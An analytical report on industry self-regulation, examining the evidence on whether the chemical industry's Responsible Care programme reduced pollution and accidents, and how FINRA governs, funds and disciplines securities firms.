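Adverse selection or moral hazard could explain members' disappointing progress. In moral hazard, a company joins in good faith and then takes less care because the programme's name protects it. Screening applicants would address adverse selection, but moral hazard requires checks on existing members.

King and Lenox found that participants in 1990 were dirtier than other firms of their size and type, and that they worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Their estimates imply that an average firm had about a 3 percent chance of belonging. If its relative emissions were one standard deviation higher, its chance rose to about 5 percent. The dirtiness of its branch and its size each made a larger difference, and an increase of one standard deviation in either raised the chance to about 9 percent.

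This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it appears, because the CMA's vote enrolled all its existing members at once. The 1990 figures therefore largely show which kinds of companies already belonged to the trade association. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

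The case for moral hazard has a similar weakness. At the firm level, members kept improving at about the same rate as before 1990, while other companies improved faster than they had before. Firms that joined or left midway did not significantly change their performance. The programme seems to have failed to make its members improve faster, but the data do not show that it led them to reduce their efforts.

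King and Lenox suggest another reason for the gap. Responsible Care may have turned the attention of activists and regulators towards companies outside it, and so helped to reduce pollution by non-members. That benefit would make members look worse in a comparison of the two groups. Under the programme's codes, members were also meant to audit their suppliers and customers, some of which may have been non-members.

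### Codes that expelled companies

If the lack of penalties attracted poor performers, a stricter code should attract better ones. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade associations' programmes across more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling companies that broke the rules.

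Lenox offers the threat of expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation. The comparison covers only four programmes, and the industries differ in other ways that could affect who joins. An association may also find it easier to expel members if its industry has few bad performers to begin with.

The chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and deliver to their customers, show how mandatory checks can make expulsion credible. Their association adopted its own code in 1991. It ended three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and nine more after it began requiring audits at members' sites in 1998. All twelve were removed for refusing to be checked, not for polluting, and the association would not publish their names.

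The distributors could be this strict because their suppliers wanted it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could switch distributors. The CMA's members were thus willing to put more pressure on their distributors than on one another. Distributors were also tired of a different audit from each supplier and preferred a single one of their own. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners.

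### What the emissions figures leave out

The best defence of Responsible Care is that it was meant to change more than toxic releases. Bhopal was an accident, and a plant's routine emissions are a poor predictor of whether it will explode. King and Lenox accept that members may have made more progress in areas that King and Lenox did not measure. They chose emissions partly because serious accidents are too rare to be of much use in judging a single firm.

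In 1995 Howard and colleagues interviewed people at 16 medium-sized members. As Nash recounts, they sorted the companies into four groups according to how they had responded:

- "Drifters" said the programme had made little difference beyond more paperwork.
- "Promoters" used it mainly to advertise what they already did.
- "Adopters" found it a useful way to improve, and involved product managers and designers as well as environmental staff.
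- "Leaders" put substantial money into it and described it as a new way of thinking.

Nearly all of the 16 companies had become more involved with their local communities. All had started auditing the firms that transported their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that did not meet the code. These changes would not necessarily show up in a plant's reported emissions.

Managers at three Canadian companies that one researcher studied also said they had changed pay schemes that conflicted with the code and had grudgingly accepted losing sales to customers who would not meet its standards. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to government targets and reporting rules, but companies and outsiders told them that Responsible Care had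 spread the cuts beyond a few leading firms.

Such interviews can reveal changes that statistics miss, but they depend on what managers choose to report, and Howard's study had no non-members for comparison. A 1995 CMA survey found that 35 percent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was. Emissions were an important part of the programme. Pollution prevention was one of the six codes, and the directors who approved the programme in 1988 also discussed using it to reduce the releases that plants had just begun reporting to the public. King and Lenox therefore tested part of what the programme had promised to do.

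### Tighter rules before 2002

The CMA had begun to add pressure by the time the study appeared in 2000. From 1994 members could ask a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to review their management systems. The reviewers checked that a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had completed a review by July 2000.

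In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice into effect, and let its Responsible Care committee see the names of companies falling behind. From 1998 each company had to set at least one performance goal and publish its progress. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of the code and circulate the list among them, much as INPO's president let chief executives see how their plants compared. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, too early to show whether these measures worked.

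The association, which had renamed itself the American Chemistry Council, made larger changes in 2002. Terry Yosie, its vice president for Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously. He said a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Outside certification of the management system itself followed.

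## Responsible Care after outside certification, 2002 to 2026

In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Until then companies had graded themselves, apart from the voluntary reviews of the 1990s. Certification became compulsory in 2005, members had until the end of 2007 to finish the first round, and they must renew their certificates every three years (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014).

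### Why the association changed the programme

Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the association, explained the decision in the magazine *Quality Digest* in May 2006. She said the law had come to cover more of what the programme required, so the share of requirements that went beyond regulation had fallen from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002. Members had stopped improving in some areas, and the programme fitted badly with the way they ran their businesses. It also had little support from outsiders, some of whom were calling for independent oversight.

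They had some reason for this. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

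Phillips did not mention King and Lenox's finding that members had improved no faster than other companies. Their research probably added to the pressure, but the association also had commercial reasons to act. Some members already had customers who wanted them to be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and by 2001 a group of members had written a version of the standard that also covered Responsible Care. In his reply to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle, Terry Yosie also pointed to the recognition Responsible Care had just received at the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development.

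Members argued fiercely over certification. None of the other national associations running Responsible Care required it. Opponents feared that it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and said that nobody had shown that management systems improved performance. The industry was also in a downturn, and companies did not want to pay for another audit. The majority thought certification would improve performance and satisfy customers.

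### What an auditor checks

A company can seek certification under the association's own standard or under RC14001, which adds 27 requirements to ISO 14001. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) sets out the first of these as a cycle:

1. The company identifies the hazards of its products and processes and ranks the risks.
2. It sets goals and gives each one a deadline, a budget and someone responsible for it.
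3. It trains its staff, prepares for emergencies and talks to its neighbours.
4. It measures its performance, audits itself, and finds and corrects the causes of accidents.
5. Senior managers review the results and decide what to change.

Each company chooses its own goals, what to measure and what counts as good performance. The standard requires a commitment to obey the law and keep improving, but sets no limit on emissions or accidents.

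A certificate shows that a company has an organised way of managing its risks, but not that the risks are small. Suppose two plants make the same product, and one releases 10,000 pounds of a solvent each year while the other releases 100,000. Both can pass if they know their figures, set targets and review their progress. An auditor would object if the second plant had no system for tracking its releases, but not because it released ten times as much.

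Auditors do not visit every plant. Kuraray's *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, a member company's account of its obligations, puts the requirement at 30 percent of a company's American sites, including its headquarters. Separate accrediting organisations oversee the auditors, which gives the auditors some independence, but the companies pay for the audits.

Members must also report performance figures to the association every year. Under the 2002 reforms, the association began publishing these figures on its website, for each company and for the industry as a whole. This exposes members to more outside scrutiny than INPO's confidential ratings do. But a company meets the requirement by reporting its figures, even if they are poor.

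### What happens to a member that fails

Certification is a condition of membership, and the stated penalty for persistent failure is still expulsion. Von Knebel observes in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards, that this penalty was hard to enforce when nobody outside the company checked its reports.

Audits give the association better evidence, but it still has its earlier reasons for keeping poor performers. An expelled company could still make and sell chemicals, though it would lose the association's help in Washington and the use of the Responsible Care name. It might also pay more for insurance, since von Knebel reports that some insurers offered discounts of up to 30 percent on pollution liability cover to companies that had put the codes into practice.

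It is unclear whether the association became stricter once it had auditors' reports to act on. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft, reported no expulsions but relied on a source from 2000, before outside certification began.

### Pollution before certification

King and Lenox had struggled to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tackled this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no other connection with pollution at the plant under study.

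For firms with several plants, they used conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, complying with Responsible Care's pollution code then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so any change in pollution there should be due to the programme. To include firms with only one plant, they also used whether a firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of plants in the same branch of the industry that took part.

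In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of joining = difference in pollution ÷ difference in the share of plants that join

If 60 percent of plants join when their sister plants face pressure and 40 percent join otherwise, the difference is 20 percentage points. If pollution is 3 percent higher in the first group, joining is estimated to raise pollution by 3 ÷ 0.20, or 15 percent. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a more elaborate method that combines several instruments and accounts for each plant's size, past pollution and neighbourhood.

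The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of the decline.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In an earlier draft of the paper, which used 2,735 plants, most versions of the analysis showed no significant effect on pollution per employee, though some showed increases of 7 to 9 percent. The plausible effects ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so any benefit was probably small. The estimates also depended heavily on correcting for which companies chose to join. Before the correction, members' plants appeared more than 20 percent dirtier.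 Afterwards, the gap was 3 to 5 percent and could have been due to chance.

The instruments could bias the estimate in either direction. If Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, Responsible Care would look more effective than it was. If Dow instead moved a dirty process from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look less effective than it was. Statistical tests revealed no such problem, but they cannot prove that an instrument is valid.

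The research also does not explain why joining would make a plant dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies treated joining as a substitute for cutting pollution. In the draft, the programme significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

### Accidents before certification

The same economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran combined the pollution data with federal records of workplace accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their data cover 1,867 firms and 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and include 304 such accidents.

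Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so the economists again needed an instrument. They chose the share of a firm's toxic releases that were "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law required plants to control with the best available technology. A firm with a high share had to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care would cost it little extra. They argued that this share should not otherwise affect accidents, because equipment that captures fumes does not stop a vessel from overheating or a worker from falling.

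The table gives their estimates of yearly accidents per 100 members' plants.

| Type of accident | With the programme | Without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 0.95 | 6.70 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 (not significant) |

These numbers cannot all be right. The second row counts only some of the serious accidents in the first, yet the model predicts that without the programme the second row's total would have been the larger of the two. The first two reductions are also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

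As a check, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. In their published study, this gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Even this smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year in property damage, given 1,037 members' plants and average damage of $26 million per accident. However, matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured.

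Li and colleagues expected firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants to be less likely to join, because they already faced heavy costs. They found no significant relationship in data from 1995 to 2010. When they applied a model like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to those years, membership no longer significantly reduced accidents. The evidence for a reduction of around 70 percent is thin, though Responsible Care may have made plants safer in its early years, before other companies caught up.

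### Why safety might improve while pollution did not

The two results are still compatible. An explosion at one chemical company can harm the rest. Barnett and King found that this spillover from accidents grew after the industry's major crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began. Chris Jahn, the association's chief executive, said in 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* that an accident at any company, member or not, "gives us a black eye".

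Routine releases attract less attention, and the federal inventory lists them by plant. A company with high emissions may damage its own reputation, but its rivals have less reason to press it to improve. Much of the harm may also fall on neighbours who cannot show which plant caused it, so the industry never pays for it.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran gave more weight to the cost of improvement. Making work safer can lower a company's insurance and liability bills, and managers can achieve some of the improvement by paying closer attention. Responsible Care's signed reports and regional meetings of chief executives encouraged that attention. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and companies gained little from reducing releases that no law restricted.

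If Barnett and King are right, the programme's success may also have weakened it, because companies had less reason to police each other once an accident at one did less harm to the rest. That would be consistent with Li and colleagues finding no safety benefit in the later years, though neither study tested the connection.

### Whether certification helped

Both of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's studies end in 2001, before anyone had to be certified. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. On average, they found no discernible effect of certification, and the result held across several methods.

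Their 2013 draft, which used a larger sample, shows how easily a simpler comparison could mislead. After certification began, a typical plant's releases to the air fell by about half among both members and non-members. Average releases fell by more pounds at members' plants, from about 190,000 a year to 120,000, than at other plants, where they fell from 98,000 to 80,000. But members had started with more to cut, and a few very large plants can dominate an average.

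The draft contained some hints of a delayed benefit. In 2009 and 2010, members' emissions fell in percentage terms relative to other companies'. Certification may have taken a few years to work, or the recession may have affected the two groups differently.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. It also found no significant effect, but serious accidents are so rare that it could easily have missed a real effect. The 2014 draft covered more plants and still counted only 55 accidents at members' plants in sixteen years. Its margin of error ran from about four fewer accidents per 1,000 plants a year to six more, and members' plants averaged about eight, so certification could have halved the accident rate without the study detecting it.

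Other features of the research also make a benefit harder to detect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. The researchers also lacked membership records for 2002 to 2004 and had to assume that companies that were members in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed throughout. Li and colleagues say the association refused repeated requests for these records.

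Research on ISO 14001 is somewhat encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which certified plants cut pollution more than others, although another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Companies choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, so those that do may be unusually committed, whereas Responsible Care required certification of every member, including reluctant ones.

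The research therefore gives no good evidence that certification reduced pollution or accidents, but it does not rule out a modest benefit, especially for safety. It covers only the first two rounds of audits and cannot show how the programme has performed since 2010.

### A safety programme run by a lobby

More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023. They must be certified, report annually and follow codes on process safety, product safety and security. The association added the security code after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the two safety codes in 2012.

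The American Chemistry Council advertises on its Responsible Care web page a worker safety rate five times better than in American manufacturing as a whole and three times better than in the chemical business overall. This does not show that the programme caused the difference, because the comparison does not adjust for companies' size or the work they do. Injury rates also include many minor injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In Li and colleagues' data for 1995 to 2010, members' plants had serious accidents slightly more often than other plants, though the difference could have been due to chance.

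According to the association's figures for 2023, as reported by 3E, members had cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 45 percent since 2017, and no employee or contractor died at work in 2023. Process accidents in the most serious category had fallen by 19 percent since 2017 but risen by 0.5 percent from the year before. Without comparable figures for non-members, it is unclear how much the programme contributed to these changes.

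Phillips called the association "largely an advocacy organization". Its Responsible Care page, which promotes its members' safety record, has also carried a banner urging Congress to renew fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on chemical safety. The fees help pay for the Environmental Protection Agency's work under the act, so renewing them would help fund the regulator. But companies also need the agency's review before they can sell new chemicals, which gives them a direct interest in how it spends the money.

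Critics have long suspected that Responsible Care is meant to stave off regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a 2007 study in which Michael Givel used the association's formerly confidential documents to argue that the program was a publicity effort for that purpose.

The association responds that the two jobs support each other. Phillips wrote that good performance is a worthy goal in itself and also makes the association's lobbying more persuasive. Jahn similarly says that members have a "tremendous incentive" to improve because they need public permission to operate and grow.

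That is a plausible reason for the association to want safer members, and it fits the evidence that accidents hurt the whole industry. But its lobbying also benefits if the public merely believes members are safe.

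## FINRA since 2007

In 2007 about 200 American securities firms, including most of the largest, belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so two private regulators examined them under two rulebooks. The NASD had separated from Nasdaq the year before, so it no longer owned a market it regulated. It agreed to take over the part of the exchange's regulatory arm that supervised member firms. The SEC approved the merger in July 2007, and the combined body became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

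The NASD's members had approved the plan in January, with 64 percent of those voting in favor. Each firm received $35,000, which the NASD presented as an advance on the savings it expected. Small firms gave up some power in return. Before the merger, every member had an equal vote for the industry's board seats, so the thousands of small firms could outvote the big ones. Since then, firms have voted only for governors from their own size group.

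### What FINRA can do to a firm

FINRA's main power is exclusion, because nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must still be a member. FINRA's examiners can demand records and testimony from any member or its employees. If a person refuses, FINRA can bar them from working for any member. It cannot compel outsiders to cooperate.

FINRA's staff bring charges before a hearing panel, and the losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, as it could under the NASD.

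FINRA's fines have limited force because only people who want to stay in the industry have to pay them. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a $1 million fine from Fiero Brothers, a firm it had expelled.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, though fee changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. In a filing on its fees for 2025 to 2029, FINRA points out that some SEC employees work only on overseeing FINRA and the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board. Every three years GAO evaluates ten aspects of the SEC's oversight of FINRA, including executive pay, and reports to Congress.

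### Who sits on the board

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 governors. The chief executive holds one seat, industry governors hold ten, and public governors hold the remaining 11 to 14.

Firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Small firms, with up to 150 registered representatives (people licensed to deal in securities for a firm), choose three. Mid-size firms, with up to 500, choose one, and large firms choose three. Fewer than 5 percent of members are large and 89 percent are small, so a large firm's vote carries far more weight than a small firm's. But large firms employ over 80 percent of registered representatives, so by that measure small firms are overrepresented.

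Before the July 2026 election, FINRA listed industry governors from JPMorgan Chase, Merrill and Robinhood, and several from much smaller firms. That month the board's chair, Scott Curtis, who is chief operating officer of the large brokerage Raymond James, won another term, according to *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026).

FINRA now wants to give the industry a majority on its board. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a board of 13 to 20 members, on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The smallest version would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Industry governors could also form a majority on the committees that handle nominations, finance and regulatory policy, though the audit committee would keep its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks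 to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces the present arrangement to the SEC's 1996 order against the NASD. FINRA has separately asked the SEC to release it from the part of that order on board composition.

FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind the scandal. It also points out that its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and it expects a smaller board with more industry expertise to work better. The first argument is only partly convincing. FINRA no longer has a stock market to promote, but its members still have an interest in how strictly it regulates them. Staff control of enforcement is more reassuring, because in the 1990s committees of members could veto charges. But an industry majority on the board would still set the budget and approve the rules those staff enforce.

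### How the fees work

FINRA gets most of its money from three fees. The gross income assessment depends on a firm's revenue, the personnel assessment on how many representatives it has, and the trading activity fee on how much it sells in securities.

The gross income assessment works like income tax, with a separate rate for each slice of revenue. The table applies the 2026 rates to two hypothetical firms whose revenue is steady from year to year.

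| Slice of revenue | Rate | Firm with $100m | Firm with $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1m | Flat fee | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $1m to $25m | 0.1827% | $43,848 | $43,848 |
| $25m to $50m | 0.3909% | $97,725 | $97,725 |
| $50m to $100m | 0.0779% | $38,950 | $38,950 |
| $100m to $5bn | 0.0549% | – | $2,690,100 |
| $5bn to $25bn | 0.0597% | – | $2,985,000 |
| Total | | $181,723 | $5,856,823 |
| Share of revenue | | 0.18% | 0.059% |

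The larger firm has a hundred times the revenue but pays only about 32 times as much. Firms with around $50 million in revenue pay the highest share of it, about 0.29 percent, except for very small firms, for which the flat $1,200 can be a larger share. The rate rises again to 0.1286 percent on revenue above $25 billion, so a firm with $30 billion would pay $21.2 million, or 0.07 percent of its total revenue.

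The personnel assessment is closer to proportional. In 2026 a firm pays $245 for each of its first five representatives, $235 for each of the next 20 and $225 for each one after that. If both firms in the table have one representative for every $500,000 of revenue, the smaller firm has 200 and pays $45,300, while the larger has 20,000 and pays about $4.5 million. The two fees together then come to 0.23 percent of the smaller firm's revenue and 0.10 percent of the larger firm's.

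At the rate set for 2026, FINRA's trading activity fee is 19.5 cents on a sale of 1,000 shares, with a cap of $9.79 per sale. Many firms pass the fee on to customers, so investors pay part of the cost of regulating their brokers. FINRA had taken in more than it needed, and it set the fee to zero for the last three months of 2026. It also delayed its scheduled fee increases by two years, according to Gayed (2026), in *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4*.

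### Whether large firms carry the small ones

FINRA reports that large firms provide about 67 percent of its fee revenue, excluding a few charges that others usually pay. The table compares this figure with large firms' share of the industry and of FINRA's attention in 2024.

| Share of the total | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Member firms | 89% | Under 5% |
| Registered representatives | 10% | Over 80% |
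| FINRA's examination time | 57% | 32% |
| FINRA's fee revenue | 12% | About 67% |

FINRA acknowledges that large firms subsidise small ones. Compliance costs small firms more relative to their size, and FINRA does not want its fees to drive them out or stop new ones from opening. It adds that large firms gain the most when investors trust the market, and that widespread misconduct at a large firm would damage that trust more than misconduct at a small one.

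This resembles Olson's argument about members with large stakes, except that Olson's large member pays because nobody else will, while FINRA's members have to pay. The subsidy also depends on the measure used. Large firms' share of fees is about twice their share of examination time, but the biggest firms pay a lower rate on their revenue than firms with revenue of $50 million or $100 million.

FINRA had 3,298 members at the end of 2023, so its large firms number fewer than 165. It does not seem to depend on any one of them. The $21.2 million from the hypothetical firm with $30 billion of revenue would be only about 1.3 percent of FINRA's operating revenue, although the firm's other fees would add to that. FINRA is therefore less exposed to one dissatisfied member than INPO would be to Constellation, though large firms could cause it serious trouble as a group.

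### The 2026 budget and the rebate

In its budget summary, FINRA (2026) expects $1,623 million in operating revenue for the year. Regulatory fees account for $1,089 million of that, and charges for services such as registration and qualification exams for another $420 million. Stock exchanges and other regulators pay most of the rest for work FINRA does under contract. FINRA's members can afford these fees and charges. Salinger (2026) reports in *How good was 2025 for brokerages?* that they made $115 billion in pretax profits in 2025, up 34 percent from the year before.

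FINRA budgeted $1,224 million for operating expenses, about 10 percent less than in 2025, after offering staff voluntary buyouts and merging departments. Investment projects and one-off costs bring total budgeted spending to $1,458 million, which would leave $165 million to add to reserves. The reserves originally came from the sale of Nasdaq, and the board wants them to cover at least a year's spending.

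FINRA leaves fines out of its budgeted income, accounts for them separately, and can spend them only on approved purposes such as training and technology. This reduces the incentive to punish firms to raise money, but not the incentive to go easy on firms whose fees pay FINRA's salaries.

In March 2026 FINRA returned $100 million of the previous year's fees to its members, after a rebate of $50 million in 2025. It first refunded each firm's $1,200 minimum fee, then divided the rest in proportion to the other regulatory fees each firm had paid (FINRA 2026). Refunding the minimum to some 3,300 firms would cost only about $4 million, so most of the money must have gone to large firms.

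Investors' lawyers objected that people who had won cases against brokers were still waiting for their money. FINRA runs the arbitration system that hears most disputes between investors and brokers. According to the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), investors failed to collect $80 million of the awards they won there between 2020 and 2024. Longo (2026) reports in *Finra $100M Rebate To Firms Blasted By Investor Advocates* that about 37 cents of every dollar awarded in 2024 went unpaid.

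The brokers, not FINRA, owe these awards. FINRA can suspend those who refuse to pay, but suspension has little effect on a firm that has already closed. FINRA defends its rebates as consistent with its non-profit status, since it had collected more than it expected. Still, the rebate was larger than five years of unpaid awards. FINRA could have asked the SEC to let it use surplus fees for a compensation fund, which would have made firms share the cost of one another's misconduct, much as nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident.

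### More examinations than investment advisers get

Investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee, do similar work to brokers, and many people do both jobs. But advisers have no self-regulatory body. The SEC examines the larger advisory firms itself and leaves the rest to the states.

The SEC's staff reported in *Study on Enhancing Investment Adviser Examinations* (2011) that the agency had examined only 9 percent of its registered advisers in the 2010 fiscal year. The rate later rose to about 15 percent. Together, FINRA and the SEC have examined roughly half of brokerage firms in a typical year, and FINRA aims to visit every member at least once every four years.

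Much of this difference comes from funding. Congress sets the SEC's budget, while FINRA can raise its fees when it needs more examiners. The 2011 study suggested three remedies: charging advisers fees to pay for SEC examinations, creating one or more self-regulatory bodies for them, or letting FINRA examine firms that are both brokers and advisers. A bill to create such a body failed in 2012. Advisers' trade groups had commissioned an estimate from the Boston Consulting Group, which found that using FINRA would cost about twice as much as paying for more SEC examinations. The groups had an obvious interest in that result, but private oversight is not necessarily cheaper.

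A high examination rate shows that FINRA is active. The effect on its members' conduct is harder to establish, because the records of brokers and advisers cover different things and the two groups have different customers.

### Brokers who misbehave and find new jobs

The best-known evidence on misconduct comes from FINRA's public database of brokers' records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used it to follow about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. Their term "adviser" includes brokers. They counted events such as regulatory penalties, criminal convictions and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, but excluded complaints that were pending or had been dismissed.

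About 7 percent of these advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely to commit a new offence as the average adviser. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those dismissed found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more people with records. The share of advisers with a record was above 15 percent at a few of the larger firms and below 1 percent at others.

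Employers do punish misconduct, but other employers undo much of the punishment. FINRA also kept many repeat offenders registered, although it had access to every record. This is partly because a settled complaint is weaker evidence than a proven violation, and some firms settle weak claims to save legal costs. Still, the pattern of reoffending suggests that the records are informative. The study has no comparison group outside FINRA's jurisdiction, so it cannot show whether misconduct would have been more common without FINRA.

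When FINRA does remove someone, other regulators may let that person keep working. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) traced people who left FINRA's supervision and found many with serious records still selling insurance or giving investment advice. These people were also more likely than their new colleagues to commit further misconduct. A FINRA bar covers only work for FINRA's members, and state insurance departments issue their own licences. Customers may not realise that the person they are dealing with has changed regulators.

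Exclusion therefore protects customers less than it appears to. INPO never faced this problem, because a utility that lost its reactor licence could not run the same reactor under another body's rules.

### Madoff and Stanford

Soon after the merger, two enormous frauds came to light, both run by owners of brokerage firms that belonged to FINRA. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in December 2008 that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of selling about $8 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

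FINRA's board asked a committee led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of GAO, to find out what FINRA's examiners had missed. The committee's 2009 report was most critical of the handling of Stanford. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources had given credible warnings that Stanford's certificates might be a fraud. The staff struggled to decide whether certificates from a foreign bank were securities, and so whether FINRA had authority over them, while Stanford's brokers were selling the certificates to FINRA members' customers.

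The committee was more forgiving of FINRA's handling of Madoff. He ran the fraud through his advisory business, which FINRA had no power to examine. But FINRA had regularly examined his brokerage, and its examiners had come across facts that deserved a closer look. The committee recommended better training in fraud detection, a faster way to escalate serious warnings, and authority for FINRA over investment advisers.

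The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had failed to uncover the fraud despite several investigations and examinations. As at Davis-Besse, the private body and the public agency both missed the problem, so self-regulation alone was not to blame. FINRA did publish a critical account of its own failures within a year, which the NASD had not done over Nasdaq dealers' avoidance of odd-eighth quotes.

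### The slow arrival of the restricted-firm rule

Some small brokerages hire large numbers of people with bad records. In 2017 a Reuters investigation identified 48 firms where at least 30 percent of brokers had serious warnings on their FINRA records. FINRA had similar information about its members but would not publish a list.

In 2019 FINRA proposed a remedy. Each year it would compare firms with others of similar size, counting disclosures such as customer awards, regulatory penalties and dismissals. A firm far above its peers could become a "restricted firm" and have to deposit money in an account from which it could not withdraw without FINRA's permission. The deposit would discourage the firm from hiring more brokers with such records and help pay customers who won awards against it.

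The SEC approved the rule in 2021, it took effect in January 2022, and FINRA made its first annual calculation that June. FINRA's staff could still decide that a firm posed less danger than the calculation indicated, and a firm that met the threshold for the first time could dismiss enough brokers to fall back below it. A firm could also argue for a smaller deposit or ask for a hearing.

These protections are reasonable for a measure that can ruin a business before anyone has proved a new violation. But they meant that FINRA took three years to get from its proposal to its first calculation, and longer to restrict anyone, although it had held the data the rule depends on for decades. If a firm takes the option of dismissing brokers, they may simply move to another firm, which would be consistent with Egan and colleagues' findings.

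### Do large firms get lighter treatment?

FINRA's examination figures can be used to argue that it scrutinizes large firms either more or less than small ones. A large firm gets at least ten times as much examination time as a small one, but small firms get about fourteen times as much per registered representative. Some of this difference is economy of scale, since an examiner can test one compliance system that covers 10,000 brokers. Large firms also employ their own compliance staff. Still, with less examination time per representative, FINRA relies more heavily on internal controls at large firms.

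Penalties are harder to compare. FINRA's largest fine was $57 million, imposed in 2021 on Robinhood, a fast-growing trading app, for misleading customers, system outages and other failures. The fine was about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue the year before, and FINRA also ordered the firm to pay $12.6 million to customers. By 2026 Robinhood's chief legal officer, Dan Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner, was one of FINRA's industry governors. This is not evidence of impropriety, but it shows how quickly a firm that FINRA has punished can gain a share in governing it.

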